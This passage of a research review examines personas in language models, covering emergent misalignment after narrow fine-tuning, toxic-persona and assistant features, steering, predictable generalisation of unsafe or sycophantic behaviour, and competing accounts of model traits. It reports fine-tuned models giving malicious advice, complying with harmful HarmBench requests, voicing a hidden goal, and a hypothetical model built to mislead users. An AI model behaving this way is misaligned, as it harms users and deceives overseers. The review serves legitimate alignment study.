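The audit also found side effects that MMLU doesn't measure. Training on the hallucination data had made the models much more likely to answer harmful requests, and preventative steering largely undid this. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of successful attacks fell from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0 to 22.0 per cent in Llama. Most of this drop came at low steering coefficients, which still left hallucination above 96 per cent. Steering with the sycophancy direction had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, it raised successful attacks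 on HarmBench from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent but slightly reduced unsafe answers on another test.

Each result comes from a single training run, so the small changes may be noise. The large changes suggest that the hallucination direction also captures something related to compliance with harmful requests. A direction can therefore prevent a change in character during training even if it isn't specific to the trait it is named after.

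### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with code that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions that had nothing to do with programming, so the narrow training had apparently changed its broader character. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on bad advice about eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. When a version of GPT-4o trained on bad car advice was asked for ten ways to make money quickly, it suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. The effect also appeared when they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers. In its written reasoning, o3-mini sometimes mentioned taking on another character,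 such as a "bad boy" persona.

#### Features that training raised

Wang and colleagues then looked for the cause inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, none of which had a trait label at the start. They compared each feature's average activation before and after training the model on bad advice, picked the 1,000 features whose activation had risen most, and steered with each one.

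The strongest of the ten features with the largest effects was active on text in which morally dubious characters speak, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned replies, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Several of the other nine were active on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

The researchers chose these ten features for their effects on misalignment, so the steering results alone are less surprising than they look. But when Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature was also among the 100 that increased most. Its rise separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. This is stronger evidence than successfully steering a model with a direction built for that purpose, because training had moved the feature before anyone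 knew what it represented. It is also one of the few such results for a large commercial model.

The feature gave some early warning of misalignment. Its activation rose when only 5 per cent of the training answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared once the share of bad answers reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The researchers also reversed the misalignment easily. Training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code reduced its score to 0.1 per cent, and training it on the same number of correct health answers reduced it to 0.5 per cent.

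Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned many characters from its pretraining text, some of them malicious. A malicious character is more likely to give bad advice, so training can make bad advice more likely by strengthening that character, which also brings out its other habits.

#### Features that training lowered

OpenAI later examined the features whose activation had fallen most, in *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025). Many were active on explanations and practical advice. The feature that fell most was strongly active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Restoring its activation reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in all the misaligned models, without making their replies incoherent.

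Lowering the helpful features in the original GPT-4o had limited success in making it malicious. Training on bad advice therefore seems to strengthen a bad character and weaken the default assistant persona, and weakening the assistant persona is not enough by itself to make the model malicious. Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that models could move away from the assistant persona in conversations without becoming harmful.

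#### Evidence from open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same pattern in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation and weakened those for the assistant's identity. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62 per cent of its replies misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

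Two other results fit the idea that training strengthens characters the model already has. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* reports that trait directions from very early in the pretraining of Apertus-8B could steer its later instruction-tuned version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that narrow training shifted activations in similar ways on the training questions and on unrelated test questions. Both findings are indirect, since neither shows which character a particular dataset will bring out.

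### How predictable the spread is

If training on a narrow subject strengthens a general character, how often a model shows that character on the training subject should help predict how often it shows it on other subjects. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested this on five instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5-7B and 14B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Falcon Mamba-7B.

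The researchers trained models to be unsafe, using dangerous advice on either medicine or extreme sports, and to be sycophantic, using flattering answers on either law or medicine. They then asked the models about other subjects, such as cooking, home repairs and finance. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, decided whether each reply showed the persona. They also varied training settings, including the learning rate (how much each step changes the weights), which ranged from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻².

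#### A line shared by different models

A plot of one percentage against another tends to bend near 0 and 100, so the researchers used the probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. It turns 50 per cent into 0, 84 per cent into about 1 and 98 per cent into about 2. On this scale, the rates were related by an approximately straight line:

probit(rate elsewhere) = a + b × probit(rate on the training subject)

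Suppose a is −0.5 and b is 0.5. A model that is unsafe in 84 per cent of medical replies has a probit of 1, so the formula gives a probit of 0 for home repairs, which is an unsafe rate of 50 per cent. Raising the medical rate to 98 per cent would raise the home-repair rate to about 69 per cent. The smaller b is, the less the home-repair rate rises as the model learns the unsafe medical behaviour more thoroughly.

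For each pair of subjects, models from different families followed roughly the same line. The fits for the 14 pairs in the main analysis explained at least 90 per cent of the variance. This figure is high partly because the learning rates varied widely, so models that had learned almost nothing would be far apart on both measures from those that had learned the behaviour thoroughly.

As a harder test, the researchers fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the new model's average. Typical errors were about 10 percentage points for both. In seven of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, R² was negative, so the line did worse than guessing the average. The worst case was OLMo-3-7B trained on sports and tested on cooking, where unsafe replies varied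 little.

These predictions are useful, but they can be made only after someone has measured the line for that pair of subjects and trained the new model. A developer can't use the method to predict in advance which subjects a new dataset will affect.

#### Training only some of the layers

In Qwen2.5-14B, common ways of restraining training, such as stronger weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and updates with fewer adjustable parameters, changed the slope little, by at most 0.13. These methods could reduce the spread of unsafe advice mainly by making the model learn less of it.

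The choice of layers to train had a larger effect. The researchers compared training only the first three layers with training only the last three. For unsafe advice, training the last three gave a lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. When both methods produced similar rates of unsafe advice on the training subject, and those rates were at least 50 per cent, training the last three led to less unsafe advice on other subjects in 94.4 per cent of comparisons. The median reduction was 28 percentage points. At lower rates, the difference was often close to zero.

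By contrast, models trained to be sycophantic were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. Agreeing with the user may be easier to carry over to new subjects than giving dangerous advice, which requires the model to know what is dangerous in each situation, such as cooking or climbing a ladder.

#### What steering added

The researchers repeated the test with steering, but only for unsafe advice in Qwen2.5-14B. They computed directions from the difference between a misaligned version's mean activations on bad and good medical answers. They then added these directions to the original model, one layer at a time and at several strengths.

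Steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and steering the early or late ones produced much less. The slope between medical advice and other subjects showed no consistent trend with depth under steering, but in training it fell almost steadily from the first layers to the last. So a developer who wants to limit the spread to other subjects can't choose which layers to train by finding where steering works best.

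This doesn't rule out a shared direction. Training the first three layers changes what every later layer receives, so it could move activations along the direction that steering uses in the middle of the model. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure whether it did. The lack of a trend is also weak evidence, because the steering slopes were noisy in layers where steering had little effect.

#### Bad advice or a bad character

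Mukherjee and colleagues use "persona" for any consistent pattern of behaviour that a short description can capture. Their unsafe persona is milder than the malicious character in OpenAI's study. Under their instructions to the judge, 25.4 per cent of replies about medicine and home repairs counted as unsafe, but only 4.3 per cent of the same replies counted as misaligned under the stricter rules from the original work on emergent misalignment.

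The linear relationship held under the stricter rules, so it doesn't depend on one judge. But most of what spread was careless or dangerous advice, and a model can learn a general habit of giving bad advice without becoming malicious. The results are strong evidence that training on one subject affects others in a regular way, but weaker evidence that it gives the model a whole new character.

### Training on depressive and paranoid choices

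In the studies so far, models trained on written answers, so they could have learned a writing style as well as a behavior. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) tried to separate the two by training models to produce only a number.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct. Each of 1,000 depression examples described an everyday situation, such as an invitation to a party, and offered two healthy responses and two depressive ones, such as staying home to avoid bringing everyone down. The model learned to answer with only the number of a depressive response. Another 1,000 examples taught suspicious responses, and a comparison version of the model learned to pick healthy ones.

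The researchers then had the models complete unfinished sentences. After "I feel", the healthy version's most likely word was "grateful", with a probability of 0.40. The depressive version's most likely words were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04), none of which it had been trained to write.

However, the model had read many like them. The depressive options included gloomy reasons as well as actions, and the model learned to choose their numbers. So it may have learned to favour gloomy text without developing a wider tendency to withdraw from people.

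Control experiments in Qwen help narrow down what the model learned. The table shows the average probability of a depressive answer on the Beck Depression Inventory and of a paranoid answer on a paranoia scale.

| Qwen trained to choose | Depressive answers | Paranoid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy responses | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Depressive responses | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| Paranoid responses | 0.23 | 0.92 |
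| Random responses | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Generally negative responses | 0.82 | 0.66 |

Training on general negativity raised the depression score almost as much as training on depression did. But it also raised the paranoia score to 0.66, compared with 0.26 in the depressive version. The depressive and paranoid versions had therefore learned something more specific than a preference for unpleasant answers. The questionnaires were a fairly easy test of this, because the model again had to choose among numbered or lettered statements, some of which resembled the training options.

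The sentence completions were less like the training task, but they used only ten psychological openings and ten factual ones, such as "The capital of France is". In Qwen, training on depressive choices changed the next-word probabilities more than twice as much for the psychological openings as for the factual ones (0.23 versus 0.10, where zero means no change). In Llama, the figures were 0.19 and 0.13, with overlapping margins of error. Some of the change was evidently not specific to psychological text, particularly in Llama.

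Milano and Marocco also compared training with role-play in longer answers. When they told the original Qwen to act paranoid, it mixed its performance with refusals and reminders that it was an AI. The trained model, without any such instruction, described a boss who gave it the silent treatment and friends who spread rumours when asked whether it believed people were trying to harm it. Milano and Marocco give examples but don't count how often either model replied this way, and the question itself suggests a threat.

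The models learned more than a set of phrases, because they produced fitting words that fine-tuning had not trained them to write. The results don't yet show a persona in the fuller sense, a character that also affects what a model does. A learned tendency to interpret situations gloomily or suspiciously would explain the questionnaires, the completed sentences and the longer answers equally well. All of these tests recorded what the models wrote or which statement they chose, and Milano and Marocco did not examine the models' activations. Researchers could extract a depression direction from the original model, check whether training had moved activations along it, and then subtract it from the trained model's activations. If the sentence completions, the choices and behaviour in a task with no gloomy wording all returned to normal, a persona would become the better explanation.

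## Role-play, disposition or measurement artefact: three accounts of the consistency

A model trained on depressive choices may be playing a depressed character, may tend to interpret situations gloomily, or may merely favour gloomy text. Researchers disagree similarly about ordinary assistants. On the role-play account, a model simulates characters it learned from human writing, and training selects one of them. On the dispositional account, a stable tendency that predicts and causes behaviour counts as a trait, whatever its origin. On the artefact account, most of the apparent profile comes from the test, because applying tests written for people imposes human categories on patterns in text.

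### The role-play account

Murray Shanahan and colleagues described language models as role players in 2023. Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic develop the idea in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) and say it is not original to them. They compare a model to an author. In one example, the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue it plausibly, the model has to represent what each character knows and wants. Later training refines one such character, which they call the Assistant.

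This means we can predict the effects of fine-tuning by asking what sort of character would give the trained reply to the prompt, since training should make the Assistant more like that character. Someone who slips security flaws into code without being asked is probably careless or malicious, which would explain why training on insecure code makes a model malicious in other contexts.

In a strict version of the idea, fine-tuning works like updating on evidence:

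new odds of malice = old odds × (chance that a malicious character writes this reply / chance that a helpful one does)

Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious character would write insecure code unasked half the time, but a helpful one only 1 per cent of the time. One example of unasked insecure code multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of malice from 1 per cent to about 34 per cent. If the user asks for insecure code and both characters would supply it equally often, the odds stay the same.

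Experiments on "inoculation prompting" fit this reasoning. When researchers trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the models did not become broadly misaligned. Another possible explanation is that the models learned to write such code when asked, so nothing carried over to other questions.

Some odd behaviour is also easier to understand as role-play. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about hiding its secret goal, the model completed the sentence with "making paperclips", a common goal of rogue AIs in stories. Developers seem to have had little reason to reward either reply.

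The role-play account is harder to test when a model behaves in ways no person would. Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8, told the user that this was incorrect, and then changed its answer again. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model was trying to portray the Assistant and failing. That may be right, but if every inhuman lapse is explained as a failed portrayal, none can count as evidence against the account. A fairer test is to predict the effects of fine-tuning before running the experiment.

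### The dispositional account

A glass is fragile if it would break when dropped, even if nobody ever drops it. How it became fragile does not matter. In the same sense, a model is cautious if something in it reliably produces cautious choices when a choice involves risk.

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take a related view, attributing beliefs and desires to a system if doing so predicts its behaviour well enough. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) apply similar reasoning to personas. They define a persona as a stable profile of dispositions that researchers can identify again in another conversation and interpret as a character with values and traits.

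On this definition, not every part a model plays is a persona. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an assistant told to play Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, still refused harmful requests, while a model induced more deeply to become Voldemort did not. In the first case, the assistant took on the villain's voice but kept its own dispositions. Researchers can therefore test for a persona by looking for behaviour that the prompt did not script, rather than by judging whether the character sounds right.

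The account also requires the tendency to cause behaviour, and Beckmann and Butlin tested one way it might. As a model writes, it stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, which its attention heads use later. The researchers took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a mystical character. Without changing the text, they shifted the stored results for the model's own replies towards the assistant, by about 15 per cent in layers 32 to 47.

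They then asked the model ten times who it was. Every time, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" and the edited one called itself a "language model". On twelve other questions, a judge's average score for the mystical character fell from 5.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9. So the character persisted partly because the model drew on its own earlier activations, not only because the words were still in the conversation. Beckmann and Butlin call the result preliminary, and it comes from one kind of conversation in one model.

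### The artefact account

The most developed statement of the artefact account comes from Meyer and colleagues, who represent each answer as a mixture of trait and response bias:

answer = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait and b is a tendency to choose high or low numbers whatever the item describes. The value of k is 1 for ordinary items and −1 for reverse-scored ones.

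On a neuroticism scale from 1 to 5, a respondent with a trait level of 4 and no bias toward agreeing averages 4 on items such as "I worry about things" and 2 on items such as "I keep my cool". A respondent with a trait level of 3 and a bias that adds 1 point to every answer averages 4 on both. Across respondents, the two averages should move in opposite directions if respondents differ mainly in the trait, and together if they differ mainly in bias.

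The two averages correlated negatively among 20,993 people (−0.69 to −0.82, depending on the Big Five trait) but positively among 56 instruction-tuned models (+0.61 to +0.81). Meyer and colleagues calculate that bias accounts for 81 to 90 per cent of the differences between models, compared with 9 to 16 per cent of those between people. Five of the models gave the same number to every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, though still more biased than people on some traits.

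These figures measure differences between models, which limits what they can show about any one model. If every developer trained its assistant to be patient, all the assistants would be patient, but patience would contribute nothing to the differences. In these data, most models' trait estimates were close to the midpoint, so any shared tendency did not show up strongly in their answers. The calculation may also overstate the contribution of traits, because reverse-scored items do not detect flattering answers and the formula counts flattery as part of the trait.

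*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* found stable differences even between models from the same provider. This account could still hold, since a habit of choosing high numbers would also make a model recognisable. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) likewise reports fairly stable profiles, with personality traits steadier than scores for psychological symptoms, but acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns of language.

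A model's profile is a measurement artefact only if it appears in the test but not when the model does something else. Showing that the profile comes from patterns learned from text is not enough, because everything a language model does depends on such patterns.

### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what each account predicts. The sources do not state every prediction, so several entries are inferences from their main claims.

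| Change | Role-play | Disposition | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| New setting | The profile holds while the setting calls for the same character | The profile holds, or varies in a regular way | The profile follows the format of the test |
| Rewording | Little effect unless the words suggest another speaker | Little effect if the meaning is the same | Large effect when the scale or the option labels are reversed |
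| Steering | Traits that belong to one character move together | Every expression of the trait moves | Answers move without a matching change in behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | The model does other things the implied character would do | The model does other things that express the same trait | The model gives similar answers to similar tests |

Repeating a test in the same setting does little to separate the accounts, because a character, a disposition and a response bias can all produce consistent answers. Reversing the order of the options is more informative, which is why it matters so much that Liu and colleagues kept the order fixed in their scenarios.

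Steering experiments also help distinguish the accounts. Kocielnik and colleagues found separate directions for self-reported risk-taking and risk-taking behaviour, which counts against treating risk-taking as one disposition in those models. It counts less against the role-play account, since a character can claim to take risks and still play cautiously. But because that account allows for both consistency and hypocrisy, its proponents need to say beforehand which one a given character will show.

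The role-play and dispositional accounts differ on which traits fine-tuning should spread to other subjects. Suppose researchers train a model to give blunt answers in the voice of a kindly old doctor. If the model has acquired only a disposition to be blunt, it should become blunter on other subjects. If training has led it to play the doctor, it may also become more patient and old-fashioned, for example by recommending bed rest. If the apparent change is a measurement artefact, it would disappear when the researchers replaced their test with an ordinary task.

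### A character that is always played

The role-play and dispositional accounts can both be true. A receptionist may be courteous only because the job requires it, but visitors can still rely on that courtesy. Similarly, if a model plays a careful assistant in nearly every conversation, it is disposed to be careful in those conversations, and the role-play account explains where that disposition comes from.

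Marks and colleagues recommend reasoning about the Assistant's preferences and values because these help to predict what it will do in new situations. Beckmann and Butlin start from dispositions and arrive at characters, so the two papers reach similar views.

The role-play account is still useful because it suggests when the disposition will fail. For example, an assistant may stop being cautious when a prompt calls for another character. The excessive cooperativeness of simulated users may be a more robust tendency, one that continues when the role changes. Jeong and colleagues cite earlier researchers who think training instils this habit so firmly that role-play prompts cannot override it.

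Parts of the artefact account can also be true. A model might have a dependable character that a particular questionnaire measures badly, in which case the results would be little evidence of whether that character exists.

### Representing traits and having them

If a model learned its characters from human writing, it should also have learned which traits people expect to find together. Geng, Abend and colleagues tested this in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026). They used ratings of 2,000 fictional characters, which volunteers had given in an online quiz on scales such as cowardly to brave, to calculate the correlation between each pair of scales. The correlation between two scales is high if, for example, characters who seem warm usually also seem forgiving.

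The researchers then looked for a direction in the model's activations for each scale. For one end of a scale, they might tell Qwen that it was Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning", and ask how it would act in an everyday scenario. They did the same for the other end and took the difference between the two mean activations. This gave usable directions for 385 scales, and they calculated how similar each pair of directions was.

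The human and model figures for these 73,920 pairs correlated at 0.77. Removing pairs that people treat as near-synonyms lowered the correlation only to 0.71. The result depended partly on famous characters. On the 220 scales that allowed the comparison, the correlation was 0.78 with character names and 0.64 without. The two main dimensions of the directions were intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had found in 1968 in people's impressions of one another.

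The directions also worked on new text. Geng and colleagues ran quoted dialogue from 256 other characters through the model, and the resulting profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with the human ratings across all the scales. In one failure, Little John's blunt lines in the Robin Hood stories made him look cold, although people rate him as a warm companion. The directions seem to capture how a character talks, which may differ from what the character is like.

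These results do not show that Qwen is warm, competent or cunning. The model has a direction for each scale, from cruel to kind and from lazy to diligent, and it cannot have all of those traits at once. It can represent how traits go together without having them, just as a novelist can know that vain people are often touchy without being either. Geng and colleagues point out that finding this matching structure does not establish that the model uses it.

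Earlier work seems to further weaken the inference that a model has personality traits because it represents them. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022), which appeared months before ChatGPT, found that language models related trait words to one another much as people do, although none of its 18 models recovered neuroticism or intellect as a separate dimension. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) recovered five factors similar to the Big Five from the probabilities that models gave to personality adjectives. Models apparently acquire this structure by learning how people use language, and they do not need an assistant persona to have it.

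To show that Qwen has one of these traits, researchers would have to find where its default persona lies on the scale, check that it stays there across situations, and test whether moving it changes the model's choices. For now, the human-like map fits all three accounts. A model playing a role needs to know how traits combine, a disposition may use the same directions in the model's activations, and the pattern would be present in text statistics anyway.

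### Factors specific to language models

Models may represent human personality accurately and still differ from one another in other ways. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* looks for those differences directly, because human factor structures often fail to reappear in models' questionnaire answers. It uses common personality adjectives to rate the behaviour of various models in 400 interview-like conversations, then looks for groups of adjectives whose ratings vary together.

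They found five factors, which they named Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion and Simple-Mindedness. Only Conscientiousness shares its name with one of the Big Five. The method let the ratings form new groups, but the adjectives came from descriptions of people.

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, started from what language models do. He wrote 300 items on 12 kinds of behaviour and gave each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 families. The answers formed five factors: Responsiveness, Deference, Boldness, Guardedness and Verbosity. The two attempts to find the natural dimensions of language models therefore produced lists with little obvious overlap. The difference may come from the methods, since one attempt used ratings of conversations and the other used models' own answers. Neither list can yet serve as a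 standard set of traits for language models, as the Big Five does for people.

Contreras's factors also failed to predict behaviour. This complicates the artefact account, because if human categories were the main problem, a questionnaire built around models should have done better. His result suggests that asking a model to describe itself is at least part of the problem.

The results from Geng and colleagues do not conflict with the factor studies, because they measured how traits combine in the characters one model can portray, while the factor studies measured how behaviour or answers vary across many models and conversations. Developers who train a model to refuse more requests might also make its answers shorter, which would link guardedness and brevity even if the two are not linked in human personality. Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*,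 concludes from a questionnaire on humour that models represent psychological constructs in fundamentally different ways from people. That conclusion seems too broad given Qwen's trait directions, though it may well hold for how models answer questionnaires.

### What would bear the trait

When someone calls Qwen cautious, the caution could belong to the weights, to the assistant persona or to a single conversation. Beckmann and Butlin ask the related question of which entity would count as a mind, and their candidates are also useful for considering what a trait belongs to.

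A model keeps only its weights between conversations, but the same weights can produce a careful assistant, a demon and a confused student. This variety is one reason the philosopher David Chalmers denies that we are talking to the model as a whole. A single conversation is more unified, because each new token draws on stored results from earlier ones. In Llama 3 70B, the 101st token has 64,000 such links to the previous 100 (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 tokens). But the character can still change during a conversation.

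Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two candidates based on personas. One is the stretch of a conversation during which a persona is active, and the other is the set of mechanisms in a model that produces that persona in any conversation. The second fits most talk of traits, because people who call an assistant patient usually mean it will also be patient with the next user.

This works only if personas are distinct enough to recognise again. Beckmann and Butlin suggest that each persona occupies a region of activation space that the model tends to enter and resists leaving. As evidence, they cite work in which training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports moved models in very similar "evil" directions. The evidence for the assistant persona is more mixed. In the Assistant Axis study, the user's latest message accounted for most of the model's position, so the model seems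 to have followed the conversation more than it resisted change. Beckmann and Butlin acknowledge that the evidence for a structured space of personas comes from one study of smaller open models.

Some tendencies may not be confined to a persona. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message that broke off just before the result of a coin toss. Heads would give the model a harmless probability problem, and tails would give it a request to help poison a city's water. The model continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time, although it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many versions of the experiment, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability, so further training had apparently changed how the model wrote the user's words as well as the Assistant's.

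They also describe a hypothetical model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a knowledgeable character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who would be telling the truth. In the second case, the model would reliably mislead its users even though none of its characters is dishonest. The tendency to mislead would belong to the mechanism that chooses between characters.

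Ordinary users can recognise an AI's character without settling these questions. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) works towards a theory of how people do this without identifying a particular individual behind that character, and doubts that the everyday idea of an AI includes activation vectors. Researchers have to be more exact, because what they compare determines what they attribute the trait to. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models, so their results concern differences between sets of weights. Serapio-García and colleagues compared 1,250 simulated respondents within each model, which tests the characters it can play. Kocielnik and colleagues compared repeated runs of one model, which tests whether a tendency varies between conversations. A trait could be stable in one of these comparisons and absent from the other two.
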